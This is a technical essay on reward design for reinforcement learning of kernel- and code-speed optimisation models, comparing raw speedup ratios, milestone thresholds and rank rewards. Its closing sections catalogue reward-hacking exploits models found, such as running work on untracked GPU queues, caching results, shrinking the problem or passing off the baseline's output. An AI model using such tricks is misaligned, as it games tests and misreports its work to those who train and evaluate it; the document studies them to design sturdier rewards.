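The exploit now has the same advantage as the two best honest programs, and it does little harm to the rest of the group. The gap between the 1.6 program and a failure is 2.54, compared with 2.70 if an honest program with a ratio of 1.2 replaced the exploit. Under the raw ratio, the exploit cut that gap from 2.92 to 0.05.

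Fixed thresholds help even more with PPO, which Dai and colleagues use for training. With thresholds, rewards lie between −1 and 3, so a critic whose predictions stay in that range is never wrong by more than 4. Under the raw ratio, an unexpected exploit measured at 100 produced an error of 99.1. Bounding the reward also matters more because their training takes only one step per batch, which leaves PPO's clipping with almost no effect.

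### The ablation

Dai and colleagues tested the reward by training a second model on the raw ratio of the compiler's time to the kernel's, with −1 for incorrect kernels. The starting model was ByteDance's 230-billion-parameter Seed1.6. As an agent, it could compile, test and time its kernels over up to 150 turns. The training set held 6,000 synthetic tasks, most of which combine two PyTorch operations. For evaluation, they used KernelBench's 250 tasks, allowed 200 turns, and took the fastest correct kernel from each trajectory.

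| Measure | Seed1.6 before training | Raw speedup | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74.0% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Faster than ordinary mode | 43.6% | 90.4% | 98.4% |
| Faster than the compiler | 27.2% | 60.4% | 96.8% |
| Geometric mean speedup over ordinary mode | 0.95 | 1.70 | 2.60 |
| Geometric mean speedup over the compiler | 0.69 | 1.25 | 2.11 |

The milestone model beat the compiler on 242 tasks, while the raw-speedup model beat it on 151. A gap of 91 tasks is far too large to come from the choice of tasks. But Dai and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so an unlucky training run could still explain it. Training in this setting was fragile. Their first attempt collapsed after 17 steps, and they needed a long warm-up of both the model and the critic to prevent another collapse.

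The comparison also changes several things at once. The milestone reward has an upper limit, ignores differences within a level, and compares the code with ordinary mode as well as the compiler. Dai and colleagues did not test a capped ratio or a logarithm, which would have shown whether the limit alone was enough. The measures may also suit one reward better than the other.

### Why a 5% target produced a speedup of 2.11

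The reward stops increasing at a 5% saving against the compiler, yet the trained model's kernels were 2.11 times as fast on average. Dai and colleagues don't explain this, so the explanation that follows is inference.

The prompt is one likely reason the figure is well above 1.05. It sets 5% as the minimum, with instructions to aim for the best possible performance and to continue for several more rounds of optimisation after reaching the minimum. Choosing the fastest kernel from each trajectory raises the average further. Neither factor explains why the raw-speedup model reached only 1.25, assuming it had the same prompt and evaluation.

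Speedups also tend to come in large steps. Dai and colleagues found that their model often merges several operations into one kernel or simplifies the mathematics. For example, it found the same shortcut for diagonal matrices as the model in *CUDA-L1*. Such a rewrite may double a program's speed at once rather than increase it by 5%. The model did best on KernelBench's second level, where each task is a sequence of operations. It beat the compiler on every task there, with a geometric mean speedup of 2.80.

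A model that almost always beats the compiler must usually beat it by a wide margin, so its average speedup must be high. Of the milestone model's correct kernels, 98% beat the compiler. If their geometric mean speedup had been only 1.06 and the logarithms of the speedups followed a bell curve, nearly all the speedups would have had to lie between 1.00 and 1.12. Speedups on real tasks vary far more than that.

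The gap between the two models probably has more to do with how each reward treats risk. Suppose the model can write a safe kernel that matches ordinary mode, or attempt a rewrite that beats the compiler by a factor $s$ but fails the tests with probability $1-p$. With the compiler 1.2 times as fast as ordinary mode, the safe kernel earns 1 under milestones and 0.83 under the raw ratio. The risky rewrite is worth attempting when

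$$4p - 1 > 1 \quad \text{(milestones)}, \qquad p(s+1) - 1 > 0.83 \quad \text{(raw ratio)}$$

Under milestones, a rewrite with any speedup $s$ above 1.053 is worth attempting if its success rate is above 50%. Under the raw ratio, a rewrite with $s = 1.3$ needs a success rate of 80%. The raw ratio encourages more risk than milestones do only when $s$ exceeds 2.67, so milestones give a model a much stronger reason to attempt ordinary improvements.

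An experiment without timing errors supports this explanation. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to speed up C++ programs, and measured running times in a simulator so that noise could not create false speedups. The reward was the raw ratio. At the start, 23.5% of the model's programs were correct but no faster than the input, and only 2.1% were correct and faster. With GRPO, the model learned to copy its input. More than 98% of its programs became correct, but even the best of 1,024 attempts averaged a speedup of 0.98. The same thing happened with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Each result came from three training runs. The raw ratio can therefore fail even without timing errors, because copying is safe and most improvements add little to the reward.

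Milestones may also shift training towards harder tasks. Once the model reliably reaches the top level on an easy task, the critic learns to predict the reward of 3, and the advantages on that task shrink towards zero. With the raw ratio, making an easy kernel faster still earns more reward. This would fit the claim that raw speedup favours easy kernels, but testing it would require results for each task during training.

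### Where to put the levels

A fixed top level becomes useless once a model can reach it on every task. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests agents on speeding up whole applications, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced a correct program at least 1.25 times faster on every task. It reached a speedup of 2x on 71.9% of tasks, 5x on 34.4% and 10x on 12.5%. A top level at 1.25x could not train this model to write faster programs for these tasks, while levels at 2x, 5x and 10x would still separate its programs by speed.

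Thresholds can instead vary by task. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, gives a binary reward for optimisation steps and sets each threshold at the speedup of a reference solution. These thresholds range from 1.2, for a step in the molecular-dynamics program LAMMPS, to 37.6, for decoding error-correcting codes in mobile-network software, so no single threshold could suit both. But someone must first write a good solution to every task, whereas PyTorch's compiler supplies a threshold automatically. Chambon and colleagues use percentiles of human programs' running times, which requires many solutions per task.

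Other recent rewards combine levels with a continuous scale. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) gives a reward of 0.90 to a correct kernel with no speedup and raises it to a maximum of 1.30 as the speedup approaches a target. Speed therefore accounts for at most 31% of the reward. Under the milestones of Dai and colleagues, half of the difference in reward between a failure and the best kernel depends on speed.

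The reward that Tehrani and colleagues used to train GPT-5 is a smooth relative of a threshold. With $\sigma$ standing for the logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, a correct kernel earns

$$\sigma(1 + s - 1.8)$$

where $s$ is measured against the compiler. A kernel that matches the compiler earns 0.55, one twice as fast earns 0.77, and one three times as fast earns 0.90. Even an extremely slow correct kernel earns 0.31, so much of the reward is for correctness. In training, the share of tasks on which the model's first attempt beat the compiler rose from 14.8% to 21.8%, a much smaller gain than the one in correctness. These figures are not comparable with those of Dai and colleagues, who gave their agent up to 200 turns.

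Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, reward speedup on a continuous scale. They use its base-2 logarithm, clipped to between −0.5 and 4, so the reward stops growing at a 16-fold speedup. They report outperforming CUDA Agent in both speed and correctness, but the size of the gain is unclear because they give it as up to 3.32-fold in the abstract and 6-fold in the introduction. They also add a reward for code structure, so the result doesn't show that a clipped logarithm is better than milestones.

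Their reward can be higher for an incorrect program than for a slow correct one, a problem that fixed levels can avoid. An incorrect program that passes four of five tests loses 0.4, while a correct program running at less than 0.71 times the baseline's speed loses at least 0.5. With the fixed milestones of Dai and colleagues, every correct kernel earns at least 2 points more than any that fails.

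| Source | How speed affects the reward | Speedup at which the reward stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Two thresholds, each a 5% saving | 1.053 over the slower-to-beat baseline |
| *Multi-step SWE* | One threshold per step | 1.2 to 37.6, depending on the step |
| *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* | Rises continuously from 0.90 to 1.30 | The target speedup |
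| Tehrani and colleagues | Logistic curve | None, but gains become tiny |
| Mahmud and colleagues | Clipped logarithm | 16 |

Adding levels weakens the case for milestones. With a new level at every doubling of speed, the reward would be the logarithm of the speedup, rounded down, and an exploit would again earn more than legitimate programs on most tasks.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues object to any single cut-off because it doesn't reward improving a result that has already passed it. In their experiment on locating objects in images, a model trained on one threshold did well at that threshold and poorly at higher ones. Their alternative, TailRL, uses every threshold at once. At each speed, it divides one unit of credit equally among the programs that are faster, so the fastest program gets all the credit at speeds that only it exceeds. In the C++ experiment, TailRL raised the average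 best speedup among 1,024 attempts to 7.7.

However, TailRL loses the protection of milestones. In the example group, the exploit is the only program above 1.6, so it receives all the credit from there to 100. Its advantage is +86.3, almost the same as the +86.8 under the mean-centred raw ratio. The TailRL experiment used a simulator, which kept out timing errors, but GPU timers can produce them.

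### Noise near a threshold

A small timing error can move a program across a threshold. In the honest version of the example group, the 1.3 program saves 7.7% of the compiler's time and earns a reward of 3. If a disturbance makes it run 3% slower, the saving falls to 4.9% and the reward to 2. Its GRPO advantage then drops from +1.18 to +0.64. Under the raw ratio, the same slowdown would lower the advantage only from +0.75 to +0.70.

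Errors of this size are common in kernel timing. *EdgeKernelBench* (2026) treats a set of measurements as stable if they typically vary by no more than 5%, the same as Dai and colleagues' margin. In *KernelBrain* (2026), the slowest tenth of runs took at least 0.2% longer than the median for one kernel and at least 7.7% longer for another. Dai and colleagues reduce the noise by reserving GPUs, warming them up and averaging repeated runs. They also exclude training tasks that take less than a millisecond in ordinary mode.

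Suppose the measured ratio still has a standard deviation of 0.05. A kernel that only matches the compiler would pass the 1.053 threshold about 15% of the time. One with a true ratio of 1.1 would pass 83% of the time, and one with 1.2 almost always. The average reward therefore rises gradually with the true ratio instead of jumping at the threshold, which gives the model some reason to aim above the threshold. But that incentive disappears by about 1.2, so noise cannot account for a mean of 2.11. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the kernel that matches the compiler would pass only 0.4% of the time.

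Milestones handle larger timing errors better than the raw ratio does. Chambon and colleagues cite a dataset of competition programs on which timing noise produced a false speedup of 1.91 for identical code. If the same error affected the program in the honest group that runs at baseline speed, its GRPO advantage under the raw ratio would be +1.41, above the +0.93 of the program with a 1.6 speedup. Under milestones, both would get +0.95.

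The best spacing of levels therefore depends on the noise. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) applies this idea to rewards predicted by a neural network, grouping answers whose scores differ by less than the network's uncertainty. In tests on instruction following and mathematics, the grouped rewards were never significantly worse than the originals and were often much better. A similar rule for speed would set thresholds further apart for kernels whose run times vary more.

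### Groups in which every program earns the same

With few levels, all the programs in a group often earn the same reward. Their GRPO advantages are then zero, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that the gradient is zero too, apart from any penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability of this for pass/fail rewards. The same reasoning extends to several levels. If a program reaches level $k$ with probability $p_k$, the probability that all $G$ programs tie is

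$$\sum_k p_k^{\,G}$$

If a model reaches the top level 90% of the time, all eight samples in a group tie at that level in 43% of groups. At 97%, this rises to 78% of groups, so most samples provide no training signal, even when some programs are twice as fast as others.

Training code can discard these groups and sample more tasks, but *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that it must generate the samples before it can discard them. This uses a lot of compute when each sample requires dozens of turns and GPU timings. PPO doesn't compare programs within a group, so tied rewards still give it a training signal until the critic correctly predicts the shared reward.

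Some ties are desirable. If eight programs all match the baseline's speed apart from small timing errors, they all earn a reward of 1 under milestones, so GRPO has no timing noise to magnify.

### An exploit alone at the top

The exploit in the example group earns the same reward as two honest programs that also reach the top level. On harder tasks, it may be the only program at that level. If the compiler were twice as fast as ordinary mode instead of 1.2 times, even the program with a speedup of 1.6 would earn a reward of only 2. GRPO would then give the exploit an advantage of +1.38, the honest programs at level 2 +0.64, and each failure −1.56.

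In the worst case, the other seven programs are all correct but no faster than ordinary mode, so each gets a reward of 1 while the exploit gets 3. GRPO then gives the exploit an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and each of the others −0.38. These advantages would be the same if the exploit's reward were 100.

PPO and mean-centred advantages keep the difference small. If PPO's critic predicts a reward of 1, the exploit's advantage is +2 before any rescaling. With mean-centred advantages, the squared advantages in this group total 3.5, compared with 17.5 in the honest version of the example group, so the exploit cannot dominate a batch. The update still makes the exploit more likely on the tasks where the model has no honest way to reach the top level.

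## The case for rewarding rank alone

A milestone reward still depends on the timer's scale, because someone has to choose the speedup ratio that counts as fast enough. A rank reward depends only on where a program ranks by speed, so if the next fastest program has a speedup of 1.6, an exploit measured at 100 earns no more than a program at 1.61 would.

Trainers can rank the programs that the model has just written for one task against each other, or rank each new program against a fixed pool of reference programs, such as contestants' past solutions to a competition problem.

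Either way, the result stays the same under any distortion of the timer that preserves order. If $f$ is an increasing function, then $f(T_i) < f(T_j)$ exactly when $T_i < T_j$. Suppose the timer adds 1 millisecond to every measurement in the example group. The baseline then takes 11 milliseconds instead of 10 and the exploit 1.1 instead of 0.1, so the exploit's ratio falls from 100 to 10, but the ranking stays the same. The baseline's speed also doesn't affect the ranking, because every program for a task shares the same baseline, so tasks with slow baselines get no extra weight.

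An exploit moves one program ahead of all the others. Rewarding rank alone does not prevent this, but it limits the reward for first place.

### Places within a group

Rank rewards come from evolution strategies, which optimise a system by sampling many variants, scoring the fitness of each, and moving towards the better ones. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) explains that when fitness fluctuates wildly, extreme values distort the gradient, which can stop the search too early or make it numerically unstable. To prevent this, the method replaces each fitness value with a function of its rank. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) reports that the exact function mattered little, as long as it increased with rank.

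*Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) presents ranking and standardisation (the operation GRPO uses) as two ways to control the size of an update. They treat outliers differently. In the example group, standardisation limited the exploit's advantage to 2.65 but nearly erased the differences between the other programs, which ranking preserves.

Choi and colleagues brought the idea to language models with GOPO, which replaces GRPO's advantage with

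$$\hat A_i = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the answer's place in its group, with 1 for the highest reward. The best answer gets +2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. In a group of eight, each place is worth 0.57.

This formula has no rule for ties. Reward model scores rarely tie, so this matters little for them, but programs that fail their tests all get a reward of 0. If the software orders them arbitrarily, one of the two failures in the example group gets −1.43 and the other −2. In a group where all eight programs fail, one gets +2, and the update strongly reinforces a broken program. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving tied answers the average of their ranks, so that when all eight programs fail, each gets an advantage of zero.

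Li, Chen and Tang (2026), in *LEAP*, handle ties with a tournament in which each answer meets every other answer in its group:

$$R_i = \frac{N_{\text{worse}} - N_{\text{better}}}{G-1}$$

Here $N_{\text{worse}}$ is the number of answers that the scored answer beats, and $N_{\text{better}}$ is the number that beat it. Ties count toward neither number. Doubling this score gives GOPO's advantage with shared places, so the two methods differ only in scale. The function in *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* equals the tournament score for the better half of the population and zero for the rest.

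LEAP trains models to write GPU kernels, but it ranks them by how many attempts they need to pass the tests, not by speed. Using the tournament to rank by speed therefore extends the method. The table applies this extension to the example group, with failures tied for last place.

| Program | GRPO, raw ratio | GOPO, shared places | Tournament | Tournament, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | +2.65 | +2.00 | +1.00 | +1.54 |
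| 1.6 | −0.35 | +1.43 | +0.71 | +1.10 |
| 1.3 | −0.36 | +0.86 | +0.43 | +0.66 |
| 1.1 | −0.37 | +0.29 | +0.14 | +0.22 |
| 1.0 | −0.37 | −0.29 | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| 0.9 | −0.38 | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.66 |
| Each failure | −0.40 | −1.71 | −0.86 | −1.32 |

The exploit moves the 1.6 program down one place. If an honest program with a ratio of 1.2 replaced the exploit, the 1.6 program would score +1.00 in the tournament instead of +0.71, and the failures would still score −0.86. Raising the exploit's ratio from 100 to 10,000 would not change any program's score.

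The number of exploits still matters. With $k$ exploits in a group of eight, the best honest program scores $(7-2k)/7$, which is +0.14 for three exploits and −0.14 for four. With four, the update makes even the best honest program less likely.

The last column is included because LEAP passes its tournament scores through GRPO's normalisation. The effect is small in this group, but dividing by the standard deviation can undo the limit on first place. If one program beats seven that tie, its tournament score is +1 and the others score −0.14. The division turns these into +2.65 and −0.38, the same advantages that an exploit gets under the raw ratio. To keep the limit, an implementation has to use the tournament scores directly.

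### Evidence from chat, mathematics and kernel debugging

Choi and colleagues tested GOPO on summarisation, chat and instruction following, using models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and eight answers per prompt. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many training steps. GPT-5 compared answers from models trained with each method for the same number of steps. For the largest model, GOPO won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summarisation and 46% to 59% on chat, where it lost at 5 of the 24 combinations of training step and sampling temperature.

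None of this evidence comes from code, and the reason for using ranks was different. A reward model learns from human judgements about which of two answers is better, so its ordering is more reliable than the size of its scores. A timer, by contrast, usually measures a real speedup to within a few percent but can easily rank two similar programs in the wrong order. The argument for GOPO therefore applies to extreme ratios, whose size is often false, but not to small differences.

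GOPO also makes larger updates. GRPO's squared advantages average exactly 1, whereas those of GOPO, in a group without ties, average

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i^2 = \frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

This is 1.71 for a group of eight and 1.51 for a group of 16, and it approaches 1.33 as groups get larger. If the answers' gradients are uncorrelated, the variance of the update grows by the same factor. Choi and colleagues connect this larger variance to their finding that GOPO moves the model away from its starting point faster. Some of GOPO's faster progress may therefore come from larger updates rather than from ranking. Running GRPO with its advantages multiplied by 1.31, the square root of 1.71, would separate the two effects.

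Rewarding rank can make extreme updates rarer even when the typical update is larger. Pronesti and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics, ranking correct answers above incorrect ones and using a reward model to order the answers within each category. The median gradient length was 0.27, compared with 0.22 for GRPO. But the length never exceeded twice its median, while GRPO's did so on 7% of steps and once reached almost five times its median.

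Their accuracy results for plain ranking are mixed. On seven mathematics benchmarks, switching from GRPO to GOPO raised average accuracy from 36.4% to 37.1% with rewards from the reward model, but lowered it from 37.4% to 36.0% with pass/fail rewards. Pass/fail rewards produce many ties, so GOPO's missing tie rule may explain the drop. The ranking that put correctness first reached 42.1%, compared with 39.5% for the best weighted sum of the two rewards. All these results come from a single seed.

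Replacing the reward model's score with speed would turn this method into a rank reward with a correctness gate. A wrong program that passed the tests would still rank above every program that failed them, and it would rank first if it also appeared to be the fastest.

The ablation in *LEAP* is the closest to kernel training, although it measures correctness. Li and colleagues compared the tournament with fixed rewards on KernelBench's 250 tasks. Both models solved 70.0% on the first attempt. The tournament model solved 80.8% within three attempts and the fixed-reward model solved 79.2%, a difference of four tasks.

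Unlike fixed rewards, the tournament scores the same result differently depending on how hard the task is. If $N_1$ answers pass on the first attempt and $N_3$ never pass, an answer that passes on the second of two attempts scores $(N_3 - N_1)/(G-1)$, which is negative on an easy task and positive on a hard one. When the tournament ranks programs by speed, a program that matches the baseline earns a positive score if most of the group fails and a negative score if most of the group is faster.

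### Ranking against human programmers

The best evidence on rewarding speed by rank comes from Chambon and colleagues at Meta, who trained models to solve competitive-programming problems in Python and ranked the resulting programs against human solutions. The model gets only the problem statement and writes one program, with no slow reference program to improve.

The original tests ran too briefly to separate fast programs from slow ones, so the researchers used a language model to write generators for larger inputs. This produced 352,740 tests for speed, and they added 430,215 tests for correctness. They began with 12,275 problems and kept 2,723 after removing unreliable ones. Only 1,302 of these had enough variation in the running times of human solutions to be useful for ranking. The researchers trained on 1,000 of them and tested on the other 302.

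For each speed test, the program's running time is ranked among the human times and given a percentile, from 0 for the fastest to 1 for the slowest. The program's score is the average of these percentiles over all the tests. Averaging was chosen from 17 ranking metrics because, on repeated timings, it was the most stable and best separated strong programs from weak ones. Repeating the measurements moved a program's score by about 3 percentile points, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart on average.

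The reward can be the average percentile itself or the program's place on a leaderboard of human averages. These two rewards may differ a lot. Suppose a program's percentile is 0.1 on half the tests and 0.5 on the other half, giving an average of 0.3. If every human solution is also fast on some tests and slow on others, the human averages might all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, which would put the program in first place. A leaderboard spreads out programs with similar averages, but it stops rewarding improvement once a program is in first place. The average percentile can keep improving until the program is the fastest on every test.

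In a tournament, an exploit lowers every honest program it beats by one place. If programs are instead ranked against a fixed pool, an exploit doesn't change the other programs' rewards and affects them only by raising the group's mean reward. Because each program's reward doesn't depend on the other programs sampled, PPO can also use it without sampling several programs per task.

### Why rewarding running time failed

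Chambon and colleagues first tried rewarding correct programs for a lower average running time. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The first column of numbers is the share of single attempts that were correct. The other columns are the shares that were correct and also ranked in the fastest 50%, 30% or 10% of human solutions.

| Training reward | Correct | Top 50% | Top 30% | Top 10% |
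|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| Correctness, added tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% | 2.7% |
| Running time, original tests | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.3% | 2.3% |
| Running time, added tests | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% | 3.6% |
| Logarithm of running time, added tests | 42.5% | 21.2% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Half-second limit per test | 47.3% | 29.4% | 17.5% | 5.5% |
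| Average percentile of 0.3 or better | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% | 6.0% |

Rewarding running time achieved almost nothing on the original tests. On the added tests, it raised the top-50% rate by about one point compared with rewarding correctness alone, but lowered correctness by about four points.

Extreme speedups cannot explain this failure, because the reward mapped running time into a fixed range, so no program could earn a huge reward. Differences in scale between problems do not fully explain it either, since a logarithm would reduce them, and the logarithmic version did no better than the linear one.

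The successful rewards in the table also both use a threshold. The percentile reward gives 1 to a program that is correct and has an average percentile of 0.3 or better, and −1 to every other program. The time-limit reward is similar, except that a program passes if it exceeds half a second on at most a tenth of the speed tests. The time limit involves no ranking, yet it came within 1.9 points of the percentile reward on the top-50% measure. Given the researchers' estimate of variation between training runs, a difference between two single runs must exceed about 2 points to be significant.

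The time limit also came within one point of the best score in 54 of the 60 ways the models were evaluated, compared with 52 for the percentile reward. So the study strongly supports using a speed threshold, but gives much weaker support for setting it by rank.

### Gated and blended rewards

Chambon and colleagues also varied how the reward combines correctness with the percentile, again using the 7-billion-parameter model.

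| How the reward combines them | Correct | Top 50% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for both: correct and fast, or nothing | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Gated, with a speed threshold | 47.6% | 29.8% | 17.8% |
| Gated, with the percentile itself | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| Blended: separate credit for each, added up | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Correctness and speed as separate training tasks | 30.3% | 21.8% | 13.6% |
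| Speed alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A blended reward gives some credit to fast programs that produce wrong answers, and it lowered correctness by about 10 points. Rewarding speed alone destroyed the model's ability to write correct programs. Gating prevents both problems. Blending did much less damage to a stronger model, CWM 32B, whose correctness was 68.3% with the blended reward and 70.2% with the single threshold.

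The single threshold gives a correct but slow program the same reward as one that fails, which the researchers warn against elsewhere. This did little harm here, perhaps because the model could reach the threshold often enough for correctness to be rewarded.

The reward in the third row comes closest to rewarding rank alone, and it did much worse than the threshold. The researchers believe that thresholds filter out timing noise before it reaches the update. The percentile reward may also have done worse because it gives speed too little weight. An incorrect program earns −1 and a correct one between 0 and 1, so moving from the 60th percentile to the 30th adds only 0.3, while becoming correct adds at least 1. Shrinking the range for correct programs to between 0.5 and 1 lowered the top-50% rate further, from 24.3% to 21.4%, which fits this explanation. Nobody has tested a percentile reward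 that gives speed more weight while keeping the gate.

### Changes to GRPO and results on larger models

With a threshold reward, many groups contain no program that passes. At the start of training, all programs in 40% to 50% of groups received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. Chambon and colleagues therefore sampled more programs per problem, using 16 in the main runs. They also enlarged the training batches, which raised the top-50% rate by up to 35% and the top-30% rate by up to 60% in relative terms.

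They use mean-centred advantages, partly so that a single timing error in a group of otherwise identical rewards does not produce a full-sized update. They weight each program's reward in the mean by the length of its answer, and they divide the loss by a fixed length instead of the answer's own. With these two changes, the positive and negative parts of the update cancel, and long failed answers no longer get a reduced penalty. They also discard samples more than 30 updates old, because the speed of the test machines can change in the meantime. Discarding old samples improved scores by about 5%.

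The speed gains carried over to two models with 32 billion parameters. The table compares training with the percentile threshold to training on correctness alone, both with the added tests.

| Model | Correct, correctness reward | Correct, percentile threshold | Top 50%, correctness reward | Top 50%, percentile threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.9% | 46.2% | 20.6% | 31.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 60.0% | 55.7% | 28.7% | 39.6% |
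| CWM 32B | 71.5% | 70.2% | 35.6% | 50.4% |

The gains in speed are far larger than the variation between runs. The researchers also say that the percentile reward preserves correctness, but this depends on the baseline. Qwen 2.5 32B trained with the percentile reward is correct as often as the version trained on the original tests (54.8%), but more than 4 percentage points less often than the version trained on the added tests.

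Better tests accounted for much of the speed improvement on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems. The researchers compared the median correct program from each model with one from a model trained on the original tests. For CWM 32B, the percentile-trained model was faster in 82.9% of comparisons, and the model trained with only the added tests was faster in 69.3%. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the figures were 72.9% and 72.5%, so the rank reward added almost nothing. CWM 32B also solved slightly fewer LiveCodeBench problems on the first attempt, 53.9% compared with 56.4% for the model trained on the original tests.

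### Small and large gains earn the same

A rank reward does not depend on how far ahead a program is. The 64-fold diagonal-matrix shortcut in *CUDA-L1* would score +1 in the tournament if it came first in its group, and so would a program only 1% faster than the next best.

Ranking against a large pool of human solutions keeps more information about the size of a speedup. If the human solutions range from 1 to 10 seconds, a program that cuts its time from 9 seconds to 2 passes many of them, while one that saves 1% passes few or none. The information is lost only where the pool has gaps or ends, so a program that already beats the fastest human solution earns nothing for a further tenfold speedup.

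Meta's CWM 32B learned mostly small improvements when trained with a rank reward. Chambon and colleagues used a language model to classify 174 differences in speed between this model and the same model trained for correctness. In 47% of cases, the rank-trained model was faster because it read input or wrote output more quickly, and in 34% because of minor tweaks such as tighter loops. Better algorithms, data structures or mathematical shortcuts accounted for only about 15%. The fastest human solutions still beat the rank-trained model on 67% of the problems where one side was faster.

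Ranking may not be the reason the model's programs changed input and output handling. Making that handling faster is an easy way to save time under any speed reward, and the researchers did not classify programs from models trained with other speed rewards. The classifier also identified the faster of two programs only 68% of the time. The researchers dropped the pairs that it got wrong too often, and these may include more of the complex improvements.

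### Timing noise decides close races

When two programs are almost equally fast, timing noise can reverse their ranking. If their true ratios are 1.00 and 1.02, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.02, the slower program wins about 24% of the time. Under the raw ratio with mean-centred advantages, this mistake changes the update very little because the two rewards are close. In a tournament of eight, it swaps two places whose rewards differ by 0.29, the same difference as between the exploit and the 1.6 program.

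The problem is worst on tasks that have no room for improvement. If eight programs are equally fast and their measured times differ only through noise, GOPO still assigns them advantages from +2 to −2. The squared advantages average 1.71, the same as in a group with real speedups from 1 to 10. GRPO has the same fault, but mean-centred ratios do not.

One remedy is to treat times as tied when they differ by less than the noise. Chambon and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, softening comparisons when a program is too close to a reference to tell them apart. The tournament formula suits this better than shared places do because it compares each pair separately. With a tolerance of 0.05, a ratio of 1.04 ties with both 1.00 and 1.08, but those two do not tie with each other, so the three programs cannot all share a place. The tournament formula gives +0.5 to the fastest, 0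 to the middle one and −0.5 to the slowest.

### A pool has to exist and stay comparable

Ranking within a group needs only the model's own samples, while ranking against a pool needs many correct programs for every task. Programming competitions provide them, though only about a tenth of Meta's original problems were still usable at the end. A KernelBench task comes with only one reference program, which is not enough to calculate a percentile.

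Chambon and colleagues suggest generating the reference programs or adding the model's own earlier attempts. The second option would also keep the pool from becoming too easy as the model improves, but it could let exploits in. One undetected exploit would do little harm in a large pool because it takes only one place, but many copies would push every legitimate program down the ranking.

A stored pool also weakens the protection against changes in the timer. The ranking stays the same only if the distortion affects the new program and the pool alike, and stored times come from an earlier state of the machines. Meta's researchers had to re-time a sample of the human programs and correct the rest with a straight-line fit, which raised the correlation between stored and fresh rankings from 0.54 to 0.96. Changing the correction used for scoring could move a trained model's top-10% rate by about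 35 points, but changing the one used in training had much less effect. For each of two rank rewards, the researchers trained eight models with different corrections and scored every model under ten other corrections. Within each set of eight, the top-10% rates usually differed by less than 3 points, and by 5 points at most. They think training is less sensitive because GRPO compares programs within a batch, so a shift that affects all of them partly cancels.

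## Whether extreme speedups are exploits, timing errors or real gains

The choice between a raw and a bounded reward depends partly on whether extreme speedup ratios are real. A reward that stops growing at a ratio of 3 loses almost nothing if nearly every higher ratio is false, but if many are real, it gives a model's best discoveries no more credit than any other good program. Most of the evidence concerns KernelBench, and the answer seems to differ for competition programs.

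### Exploits that inflate the ratio and exploits that match the baseline

*CUDA-L1*, by Li and colleagues, gives the clearest count of exploits from a training run. In the first version, 82 of the model's 250 programs (33%) ran work on a GPU queue that the timer did not track. The reported overall speedup of 18x was entirely artificial. After the repairs, the average was 3.12x. If 18x is a plain average and the other 168 programs already averaged 3.12x, the 82 exploits averaged about 48x. This estimate is rough because the training also changed between the two versions.

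Besides returning placeholders computed after the timer stopped, the same model found two other ways to make its programs look fast. Some programs saved their results and returned them whenever a new input occupied the same memory address. These results were wrong for the new input, but the test allowed small differences, and in a few cases they were close enough to pass. Other programs solved a smaller problem than the task specified, for instance by processing a smaller batch.

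*KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's developers at the Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a program that computes nothing. The evaluation reads the program's output from memory that still holds the baseline's correct answer. The developers add that after they patch known exploits, new ones appear that are often harder to detect.

Many exploits don't raise the speedup ratio. Tehrani and colleagues found six kinds of exploit while training GPT-5, and most of their examples leave the computation to PyTorch's own operators. The model then gets the reward for a correct answer without writing a kernel. The table combines these six kinds with the exploits above. Its last column gives the effect each program's design should have on its speedup ratio relative to PyTorch's ordinary mode.

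| Exploit | What the program does | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Untracked queue | Runs work where the timer does not look | Inflates it |
| Lazy evaluation | Postpones the work until the timer has stopped | Inflates it |
| Result caching | Returns an earlier result | Inflates it |
| Shrunken problem | Processes less data than the task specifies | Inflates it |
| Memory reuse | Passes off the baseline's output as its own | Inflates it |
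| Baseline kernel | Calls the standard operator | About 1 |
| Identity kernel | Calls the standard operator, then copies the output | Slightly below 1 |
| No-op kernel | Adds zeros or multiplies by ones | Slightly below 1 |
| Unused output | Runs a custom kernel and ignores its result | Slightly below 1 |
| Ghost optimisation | Contains a custom branch but never takes it | About 1 |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a custom kernel but never launches it | About 1 |

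Baronio and colleagues had to ban copies of the reference program. These copies also belong in the lower half of the table, where a cap or logarithm makes no difference.

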